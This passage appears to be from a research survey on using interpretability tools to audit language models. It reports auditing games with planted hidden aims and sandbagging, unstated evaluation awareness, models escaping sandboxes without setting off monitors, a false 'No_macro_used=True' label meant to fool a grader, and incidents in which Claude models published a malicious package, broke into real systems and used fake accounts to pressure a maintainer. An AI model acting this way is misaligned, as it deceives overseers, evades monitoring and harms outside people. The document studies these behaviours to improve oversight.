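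White-box tools helped mainly on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. On these models, the average success rate was 46.9 per cent with a white-box tool and 40.2 per cent without one. On models given the stronger training, white-box tools lowered the success rate by about 3.5 points for those trained on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on conversations. The models trained on conversations and given the stronger training were the hardest in the benchmark, and no tool raised the success rate on them by more than 2.1 points over ordinary chat.

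For one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, white-box tools helped the agent on the easiest version, but black-box tools helped at least as much. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle. It succeeded in 15 with either of two black-box tools that generated prompts.

The comparison probably understates what white-box tools can do. The black-box tools could generate up to 100 prompts at a time on a subject the agent suggested. The SAE, logit lens and activation oracle tools returned results only for a fixed set of 50 general prompts, so the agent couldn't apply them to a suspicious answer. A behaviour that appears only in discussions of particular laws may have little effect on the activations on a general prompt.

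A tool can also produce good evidence without improving the agent's results, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool at all, as in two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion. In other cases the agent couldn't interpret the evidence. For the model that cheated on coding tests, the SAE returned a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

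It is easier to recognise evidence for a known behaviour than to guess the behaviour from the evidence. Researchers who evaluate a tool by checking its output against the right answer will therefore overestimate how much it helps an auditor. More capable agents may narrow the gap.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model could hide a dangerous ability from its evaluators by deliberately doing badly on a test, which is known as sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game led by the UK AI Security Institute, in which one team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but could have odd habits meant to confuse the auditors.

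In the first phase, the auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. Reading transcripts and varying the prompts did not reliably expose underperformance, and often made the harmless models look suspicious. Linear probes for deception did better and correctly flagged one underperforming model on many tests, but the decoys' odd habits also triggered them. The auditors had trouble deciding how much to trust the probes.

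In the second phase, the auditors could also train the models. Training on a single correct example from the test in question restored both underperforming models to full performance. Some harmless models also improved, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been holding back. The auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly.

A developer who wants to know what a model can do may not need to answer that question, because the training brings out the ability either way. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for now, but they warn that passwords may be easier to overcome than underperformance that comes from a model's own goals. They tried SAEs only after the game, when they knew the answers, so the promising results are weak evidence that SAEs would have helped.

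### How well planted flaws stand in for natural ones

Auditors can do very well when a model does little to hide what it is doing. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues' *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag either of the two harmless ones. The researchers had not trained the three models to conceal their behaviour.

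Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues recreated the reward-model-pleasing model in Llama 3.3 70B and trained it against an automated interrogator to make it harder to question. Its confession rate fell almost to zero. Prompts that had worked on the original, such as asking it to write the user's message, also failed. The model still acted on the biases, including the five it hadn't been trained to act on.

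An SAE trained on the ordinary Llama model still had a feature that became active both when the new model acted on different biases and when it read the made-up documents. But the researchers already knew what they were looking for, and they did not test whether the feature would help someone who didn't. In the original model, the feature responded to machine learning, chemistry and other technical subjects, so its usual meaning would have given an auditor only a vague lead.

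A planted flaw is still artificial even if the model is trained to hide it. Narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in activations that can make white-box tools look more effective than they are, but it can also damage the model in ways that make the tools look less effective.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined models that other researchers had released. In one set, the models' written reasoning had become easy to distinguish from the original model's, and their chat quality had fallen to about 86 per cent of the original's. Retraining 80 of these models on pairs of better and worse answers, instead of on answers to copy, repaired much of the damage. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most.

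They found a similar pattern in 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which compares several ways of planting the same quirks. The logit lens revealed quirks better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. These are correlations, so something else about the training could explain both the damage and the poor results. They are still a good reason to test a tool on the same flaw planted in several ways.

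Wang and colleagues recommend moving the finished model's weights part of the way back towards the original's:

W = (1 − q)W(original) + qW(flawed).

If training changed a weight from 2 to 3, setting q to 0.7 keeps 70% of the change, making the weight 2.7. A smaller q undoes more of the damage but also weakens the flaw. Mixing ordinary chats into the training data is a common way to reduce readable traces, but they advise against doing it routinely because some models trained this way had worse chat quality and less natural reasoning.

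Researchers can also study behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, had an AI agent search models' answers for unexpected behaviour and edit the prompts to find out what caused it. In one case, Google's Gemma made a coding error, apparently because a function's parameters had misleading names. A second agent then had to predict whether an edit, such as renaming the parameters, would change the behaviour.

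The researchers gave this second agent an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE, all of which had helped in earlier auditing games. None improved its predictions compared with reading the transcript alone, across two target models and three families of predicting models. The tools' output usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other. The transcript usually showed both already.

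The result is a serious reason not to assume that success in auditing games carries over to natural behaviour. But the test measured a different skill, because the agent already knew which behaviour to explain, whereas an auditor first has to find it. Karvonen and colleagues also note that most of the behaviours were simple, and that more sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer representations.

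### The value of interpretability alongside simpler tools

A developer with the training data should first search both the pretraining text and the fine-tuning data. The NLA results suggest that interpretability can still help when agents look in the wrong part of the data. Interpretability could matter more when no particular documents caused the problem, but the reward-model game can't test this because its documents contained the answer.

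The NLA had its clearest advantage when auditors had no training data, which is the usual situation for outside auditors. That evidence comes from one hidden aim in one model, and the auditors still failed at least 85 per cent of the time. AuditBench suggests that more varied prompts would help outsiders who can only send prompts a lot, at least on the easier models.

No agent in these games had all three of AuditBench's best prompting tools, the full training data, and an NLA it could apply to any answer. Giving an agent all three and then removing each in turn, at the same total cost, would show how many flaws auditors find only by looking inside the model.

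## Audits and incident investigations at AI companies

Anthropic has published detailed accounts of using activations to audit models before release and to investigate real incidents. OpenAI has studied persona features in its own models, and Google uses probes to screen conversations with Gemini, but neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have published anything comparable. They may do similar work privately, but the public evidence comes mostly from one company examining its own models.

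### Suppressing the recognition of a test

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers studied how evaluation awareness affected Claude Sonnet 4.5 by finding representations linked to recognising a test and suppressing them with steering. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, so recognising those tests had apparently improved its behaviour. Steering has side effects, so the higher rates don't precisely predict how the model would behave outside a test.

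### Awareness that the model doesn't state

Auditors also need to know how often a model recognises a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this in Claude Opus 4.6 with natural language autoencoders (NLAs). In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to retire it and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But one NLA description contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

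The researchers turned such descriptions into a measurement:

1. Pick 50 random tokens from the model's responses in a transcript, leaving out its tool calls.
2. Generate an NLA description of the activation at each token.
3. Have a grader model decide whether each description refers to a test, and not just to the format or subject of the task. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97 per cent of 186 descriptions.
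4. Count the transcript as aware if at least one of the 50 descriptions refers to a test.

They applied this to seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. The share of aware transcripts was above 5 per cent on 10 of the 16, and on 7 of those 10 the model never said it was being tested. Only on the blackmail test did the model state its awareness in more than 5 per cent of transcripts.

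Nobody can observe the model's actual belief, so the researchers tested the measurement by making three changes to the conditions that should affect that belief and checking whether the measurement changed accordingly.

They first compared the evaluations with real use, including conversations that Anthropic's filters had flagged as harmful, which look more like safety tests than ordinary conversations do. Measured awareness was low in real use. It appeared in 2 of 50 internal coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. The researchers treat this 4 per cent as a rough noise floor, but with only 50 sessions the true rate could be anywhere from under 1 to about 14 per cent. A score just above 5 per cent on an evaluation is therefore weak evidence that awareness is higher there than in real use.

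The second check used steering vectors, which the researchers made from the difference between a prompt that said the model was being tested and a matching prompt that didn't. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards awareness raised the measurement and steering away lowered it.

For the third check, Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

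Together, these checks make it likely that the measurement tracks something related to evaluation awareness, but each has an alternative explanation. The steering experiment adds a "testing" vector to the same activations that the NLA describes, so it may show only that the NLA can detect the vector. Rewriting a prompt changes the text as well as any belief the model has about it, and exam questions are recognizable from their text, so the measurement may reflect the text rather than the model's belief.

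The percentages are also not calibrated, because they depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. A score of 20 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the model thinks it is being tested a fifth of the time. If one description in a thousand mentions a test, sampling 50 tokens flags about 5 per cent of transcripts, while sampling 500 would flag about 39 per cent. On the blackmail test, the NLA found awareness less often than the model stated it. Sampling 50 tokens out of several thousand will often miss the relevant passage, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to an explicit statement didn't mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measurement only to compare evaluations or conditions.

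Asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation takes less compute than using NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer NLAs because the question could prompt the model to connect clues it hadn't connected earlier, and because a deceptive model could lie. They acknowledge that this question or a linear probe might also work, so it is unclear whether NLAs do better than either.

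### From prevalence to effect

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which reports its tests of the two models, uses a different measure. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores the evidence for evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

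cheema objects that the card says little or nothing about how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. This is a serious gap, because awareness could make a test too optimistic or too pessimistic. A model might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or behave recklessly because it thinks nobody real can get hurt. An experiment like the one on Sonnet 4.5 could provide an estimate, especially if researchers also compared the results with those from more realistic prompts.

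Detecting unstated awareness also matters less when a model states its suspicions. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases in one test. For such a model, auditors mainly need to know how the suspicion affects its behaviour.

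### Models that are harder to monitor

Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions, its written reasoning or both. AISI's December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Several of them had warned of the trend in May in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which drew on 25 interviews with experts.

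According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, and did so without writing any working. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. The report has no data on how often models do this without instructions.

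In another experiment, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. These figures exclude refusals, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 per cent of its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs there. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complex actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off.

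A model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing anything down can also do more planning that a text monitor cannot detect. This strengthens the case for reading activations, but it doesn't show that current tools can recover the unwritten steps.

### English questions with Russian answers

Interpretability has been more clearly useful for explaining odd behaviour that auditors had already noticed. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The word "vodka" does not seem to have caused this, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found references to Russian in the NLA descriptions of tokens before it, and the model still answered in Russian when they changed the word to "champagne".

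They then examined five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each one, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model began to write in it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to treat the user as a non-native English speaker, often before the prompt contained any plausible clue.

This suggested a fault in the training data. If someone had translated a Russian user's prompt into English but left the answer in Russian, the model would have learned to look for signs of a user's "real" language. The researchers searched the data and found such examples.

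The finding is convincing because the training data support it independently of the NLA. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would test more directly whether they caused the behaviour. A simpler investigation might also have succeeded, since an engineer who saw English questions with Russian answers could have searched the training data for the same mismatch. The NLA helped by directing attention to the user's supposed first language rather than the word "vodka".

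### A rigged tool and a false label

Another investigation concerned whether Opus 4.6 was being deceptive. A user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The system prompt said that users couldn't see the tool's output and that the model should report results accurately. Opus 4.6 answered 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned 492.

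The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and later used that answer instead of the tool's. They also referred to deception and to an incorrect result, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the conflict at that point but had not planned to deceive.

They checked this with an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem. When it wrote its answer, the model drew on both its own result and the tool's, but more on its own. The graph is good evidence for the account of where 491 came from but much weaker evidence for the claim about deception, which rests mainly on the position of a few NLA statements.

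A case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview looks more like deliberate deception. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros (short commands that stand for longer pieces of code). It used one anyway, and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. Its written output didn't explain why. The NLA descriptions described the line as a way to mislead a presumed grader.

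Anyone who read the script carefully could have found the false label, so the NLA wasn't needed to detect the misbehaviour. The NLA's output suggested a motive, which matters because a careless mistake and an attempt to fool a grader call for different changes to training. But the evidence for that motive is a single published transcript and one tool that is known to invent details. The "reward" and "penalty" experiment on Opus 4.6 doesn't confirm the NLA's output for Mythos Preview.

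### The cybersecurity incidents

In 2026, Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. According to the exercise prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

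Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. In July, Anthropic largely accepted that the model believed this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, after its researchers had compared the model's statements with several other kinds of evidence, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model had written.

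| Method | Result for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Show the model each tool output separately | It judged 79% to come from real systems; during the incident it clearly said so in 1% of its actions |
| Add realistic details just before the decision to publish the package | It said the target might be real in 88% of reruns instead of 11%, but went ahead about as often (45%) |
| Ask about harm in a "private" note | It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time instead of 13% |
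| Measure similarity to activations that precede words such as "probably" | Elevated at 11.6% of tokens in sentences that called the environment simulated; 8.2% in matched text |
| Apply an NLA where the reasoning called the environment simulated | 44 of 234 actions (19%) had a description that suggested it was real |
| Apply an NLA to answers that denied any harm | 103 of 2,430 (4%) had repeated signs of rationalisation |

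The first three methods, which require no access to activations, provide the clearest evidence that Mythos 5 could recognise a real system but interpreted what it found in a way that let it continue. The model stopped trying to publish the package by its original route only when the researchers added a line stating outright that the target was a live host on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of reruns.

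The internal evidence supports the same conclusion but is much weaker. The fourth method in the table, which Anthropic calls the template lens, found a difference of only 3.4 percentage points. The 19 per cent figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the NLA would indicate "real" for a simulated environment. Researchers could measure this by running the NLA on transcripts from properly isolated exercises. Anthropic itself points out an innocent explanation for the signs of rationalisation. The model was writing an argument for continuing, so a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarise the text.

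The results were more mixed for a second model, an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. The second model broke into the systems of unrelated companies after its assigned target shut down. The NLA showed consistent signs of rationalisation at one point, when the model had established that its internet access was real but kept finding reasons to continue. Otherwise, the white-box analysis of its reasoning found no evidence that it was hiding doubts.

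The researchers also asked this model whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers it said no, but in 210 of those it carried on anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. Ten of the 210 had repeated signs of rationalisation. The researchers found no reliable signs in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This difference may be due to chance, because the model stopped in only 15 of the 225 answers. At a rate of 10 in 210, there is about an even chance of finding no signs in 15 answers.

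Anthropic calls the white-box results for Mythos 5 inconclusive on their own. It trusts the models' written reasoning and their answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, and is less certain about rerunning edited transcripts and about interpretability. Experience is a reasonable basis for this ranking, but written reasoning misled the company in July. In a later test, a new monitor that reads the models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Other safeguards, including Anthropic's new live blocking monitors, caught the behaviour.

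Investigators at AISI reached similar conclusions about another incident, apparently without using activations. During one of AISI's own tests, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer (AISI, 2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and studied what the model did and wrote. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The investigators recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model writes that it is in a simulation.

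Internal evidence might contribute more to explaining why newer Claude models behave better in recreations of the incidents, which these investigations left unsettled. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause is better training or the models recognising the test. In Anthropic's recreation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Researchers could suppress the representation of being tested in these models and rerun the recreation. A large change in behaviour would suggest that recognition explains part of the difference.

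### The weight of internal evidence in a safety judgement

Anthropic's overall judgement about dangerous misalignment rests on much more than interpretability. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, builds its case from eight claims. One is that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that broadly affects their behaviour without the company noticing. Four arguments support this claim, based on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, how the company trained the current models, and its alignment assessment.

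Evidence from activations would mainly support the alignment assessment, alongside behavioural tests. The argument also relies on claims about the models' ability to hide dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that would limit any harm, so it wouldn't fail if the internal evidence were worthless. But the report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. That would most weaken the behavioural tests, which internal evidence should be able to check.

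METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the internal version of the report and kept the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

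The October review couldn't independently check the internal evidence because its reviewers had only a written report. They could judge whether the report's conclusions followed from the evidence it described, but they couldn't apply an NLA to other transcripts, try another layer or measure how often the NLA raises false suspicions.

METR has had more access at other times. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Opus 4.6, Anthropic supplied an unredacted report and other materials. METR thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly but would benefit from more analysis in places. Anthropic also agreed to let METR investigate the cybersecurity incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees who may share confidential information. In describing the agreement, Anthropic doesn't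 say whether METR can run interpretability tools on the models.

Giving a reviewer more access doesn't necessarily let the public check the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerned the speed of research, not activations, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which depended on redacted material, but readers have to trust its judgement.

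Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside evaluators need the same access as employees, from early in a model's development. It gives evaluation awareness as one reason why testing only the finished model isn't enough. Such access would let evaluators repeat an analysis of activations, but they would also need an agreed way to interpret the result. Cotra warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would try to undermine human control. If each company chooses its own layer, number of tokens and grader, an evaluator can confirm that an awareness score is correct without knowing whether it is low enough to be reassuring.

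Outsiders can already check some of this work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and NLAs for several open models. Anthropic published the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so anyone can read the model's reasoning and dispute the company's interpretation of it. A critic would need access to Mythos 5's activations, however, to dispute the NLA results.

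## Whether interpretability can show that a danger is absent

Before releasing a model, a developer may want to argue that it has no mechanism for deceiving the people who oversee it. A safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) based on this point would need a claim about the whole model. An interpretability study supports the narrower claim that researchers examined certain activations, on certain inputs, with certain tools, and found no such mechanism. Amodei has suggested that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks. This would also require a claim of absence, because developers would have to know that no jailbreak remained.

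### What a clean result is worth

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, which is equally likely to lie anywhere in the model's computation. Researchers examine 30 per cent of the computation perfectly and find nothing. Of 1,000 such models, 100 would have the mechanism, and the researchers would find it in 30 of them. They would find nothing in the other 970, but 70 of those would still have it, so finding nothing lowers the chance that a model has the mechanism only from 10 to 7.2 per cent.

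In general, if p is the chance of danger beforehand and f is the chance that the inspection would find an existing mechanism, the chance that remains after a clean result is

p(1 − f) / (1 − pf).

Reducing 10 per cent to 1 per cent requires an f of about 0.91, and reducing it to 0.1 per cent requires about 0.99.

A clean result is stronger evidence of safety if researchers know where to look. If the 30 per cent they examine has an 80 per cent chance of containing any dangerous mechanism, finding nothing there lowers the chance of danger from 10 to 2.2 per cent. But they would need evidence for the 80 per cent, and the calculation assumes perfect tools, which they do not have. In the auditing game with the model that pleased reward models, agents with a natural language autoencoder but no training data found the hidden aim in at most 15 per cent of attempts. At a 15 per cent success rate,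 one failed audit would lower the chance of danger only from 10 to 8.6 per cent.

Researchers can also miss a danger because of the inputs they choose. A backdoor that responds to one phrase may have no detectable effect on the activations for any prompt without that phrase.

### The part that dictionaries leave out

SAEs reconstruct activations with some error, and a dangerous feature could be in the part they miss. If the error consisted only of features the dictionary had not yet learned, larger dictionaries would gradually remove it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark tested this in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), using two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They split the error into a part that a linear function of the original activation could predict and a part it could not.

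In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the remainder stayed about the same size as the dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude, as long as the number of active features stayed fixed. Larger SAEs also had trouble with mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the remainder alone, the reconstructions were worse and the features harder to interpret. Leaving the remainder out raised the model's loss in proportion to its size, so it isn't harmless noise. Searching for a better code for each activation reduced the remainder only slightly, while using SAE outputs from earlier layers reduced it more.

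These experiments don't show that the remainder contains anything dangerous, and it seems to contain fewer unlearned features than the predictable part. But SAE error as a whole can contain information that matters for safety, as Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests showed.

### Replacement models that compute something else

Circuit tracing relies on transcoders, so an auditor has to know how closely they imitate the real layers. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested SAEs and transcoders for five small open models by rewording sentences and comparing the 20 strongest features before and after. They scored the overlap by dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one, so two lists that share 10 features would score 10/30, or 0.33.

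When a single word was replaced with a synonym, the score in the worst layer was between 0.27 and 0.70, depending on the model and tool. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, it was between 0.05 and 0.38. In one example, the strongest features for a sentence about cultivating a pathogen changed to features about workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on them would have let the request through. Some of this instability comes from the models themselves. GPT-2, for example, changed its predicted next token after 21 per cent of the single-word replacements.

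Ladner and Althoff also used a verifier, a program that calculates a limit on how far a transcoder's output can differ from the real layer's output over a region of possible activations. In GPT-2 the possible difference was substantial and grew in later layers. Deliberately chosen inputs also produced growing differences, so overestimation by the verifier doesn't explain the trend. Using the verifier while retraining one GPT-2 SAE cut the limit by about 90 per cent. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to survive rewording. The verifier also had to treat each layer separately, because such programs can't yet follow a set of inputs through an entire language model.

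Even if a replacement always gave the right output, it might compute that output differently. *AlgZoo* (2026), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a network of 432 parameters that finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers. ARC's researchers worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons do. Each computes roughly the maximum of the numbers, leaving certain ones out. Using the same idea, the researchers built a network by hand that was 99 per cent accurate, compared with 95.3 per cent for the trained network. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in their own version, so they still didn't know how the trained network does the task.

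A stricter standard, called causal abstraction, requires that changing a variable in the explanation has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the model. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) sets out related axioms and applies them to a one-block transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. Anthropic's researchers tested one causal link this way in a much larger model, Claude, when they replaced its representation of Texas with that of California. Showing that a danger is absent would require such tests for every link that could contribute to the dangerous behaviour.

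### Backups and harmless-looking labels

Researchers often test whether a component matters by removing it, but another component may then take over its role, as some attention heads do in GPT-2 small. To rule out such backups, researchers would have to remove components in combination. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, not counting combinations that include MLPs.

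Removing components one at a time can also make them look more important than they are. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a toy circuit with three components, two of which cancel each other out. Removing any one of the three breaks the output, so all of them seem essential, but removing both of the components that cancel leaves the output correct.

Auditors can also find the right feature and dismiss it because of its label. The feature linked to reward-model bias in the auditing game normally responded to technical subjects, which would not seem alarming. Any detector can become less reliable if a model is optimised against it.

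### Proofs based on explanations

A proof could cover inputs that researchers never tried. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 parameters. With only 16.8 million possible inputs, the researchers could also try them all and compare the result with what they could prove.

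The explanation is that the head attends much more strongly to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. A proof based on this explanation checks many inputs at once. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof assumes the worst possible value.

| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
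| Split the model into its main paths and check each exhaustively | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use the explanation of how the head works | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without a technique for combining bounds more tightly | 34.9% | 2 million |

The shorter proofs need more understanding, and they guarantee less because that understanding is incomplete. Gross and colleagues identify compounding errors as a major obstacle. The main pattern in the matrix that controls the head's attention was about 620 times as strong as the next. But when they simplified the matrices that make it up one by one and assumed the small errors combined in the worst possible way, the proof guaranteed almost nothing. The problem could be far worse in a deeper network. If each of ten layers could at worst triple an error, a proof would have to allow for the error growing 59,049-fold, even if real errors mostly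 cancelled out.

Later work has extended the method to other small networks, including the permutation networks of Wu and colleagues. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains the MLP in networks that do modular addition. Earlier explanations had treated this MLP as a black box. With the new explanation, researchers can bound the model's error without trying every pair of inputs.

Other researchers prove claims about parts of a model. Hadad and colleagues find circuits in vision models that provably agree with the full network across a continuous range of inputs. They report that tiny changes to the input can break circuits found by ordinary sampling. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend findings about attention from a single input to a limited region around it. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to check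 claims about small circuits and explicitly doesn't aim to verify arbitrary language models. In August 2026, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* still described proof and verification methods as limited to small models because they are hard to scale.

A guarantee of 95.3 per cent accuracy also leaves about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs uncovered, and one of those is enough for a backdoor. Researchers could try to prove a statement about every input instead, but they would have to define the forbidden behaviour mathematically. "Outputs the largest number" is easy to define, but nobody has a comparable definition of deception, and researchers can't even agree on labelled examples of it.

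ARC is pursuing estimates instead of proofs. Its researchers used the weights of a ten-parameter network to calculate that the network makes about one error in 13,000. Measuring this by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of trials. The same approach could help estimate the likelihood of disasters too rare to show up in tests. To show with 95 per cent confidence, by testing alone, that a failure happens less than once in a billion uses, a developer would need about three billion trials without a failure. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by FAR.AI, methods that use a model's internals have done better than naive sampling at estimating the chance of rare outputs.

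So far ARC has got this to work well only on tiny networks. The largest one that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. For the 432-parameter network, ARC would have considered it a major breakthrough just to estimate accuracy from the weights as efficiently as by sampling. In August 2026, Hilton still described such models as remarkably hard to interpret fully (*Miniature mathematical mysteries*).

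### One layer of defence, or complete understanding

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind no longer believes that interpretability is a realistic way to make safeguards for powerful AI highly reliable. The earlier view rested on the argument that a deceptive model can give testers the answers they want, but that faking its internal computation would be much harder. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) rejects this argument because it holds black-box methods to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. Researchers have no independent record of what a model is computing, so they can't measure how much they have missed. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy special-case rules alongside their cleaner mechanisms. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the cleaner part, but isn't sure.

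Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doubts that black-box methods can achieve this for superintelligent systems either, and he recommends combining imperfect methods that fail in different cases. Probes could be a first check that runs on everything. Steering could make a model less likely to recognise a test, and feature dictionaries could suggest explanations for strange behaviour. He is more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned than about using it to rule out misalignment.

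The evidence since 2025 mostly supports Nanda's argument. Probes and steering have proved useful alongside other methods, but auditors have missed planted flaws too often for a clean audit to be strong evidence that a model has none. His argument looks weaker on the alternatives to interpretability, because he thought monitoring models' written reasoning was probably a better first investment, and the UK AI Security Institute has since found that models are becoming harder to monitor. This makes evidence from models' internals more valuable as an additional check, but no more reliable.

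In December 2025, Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards tasks with measurable results. A few days later, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He compares behavioural tests to print statements added to a faulty program, which reveal a little each and can mislead when taken together. Full understanding would be like a debugger, which shows at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao also expects that developers who know why a safety method works will have a better idea of when it will fail, which matters if future systems look very different from today's.

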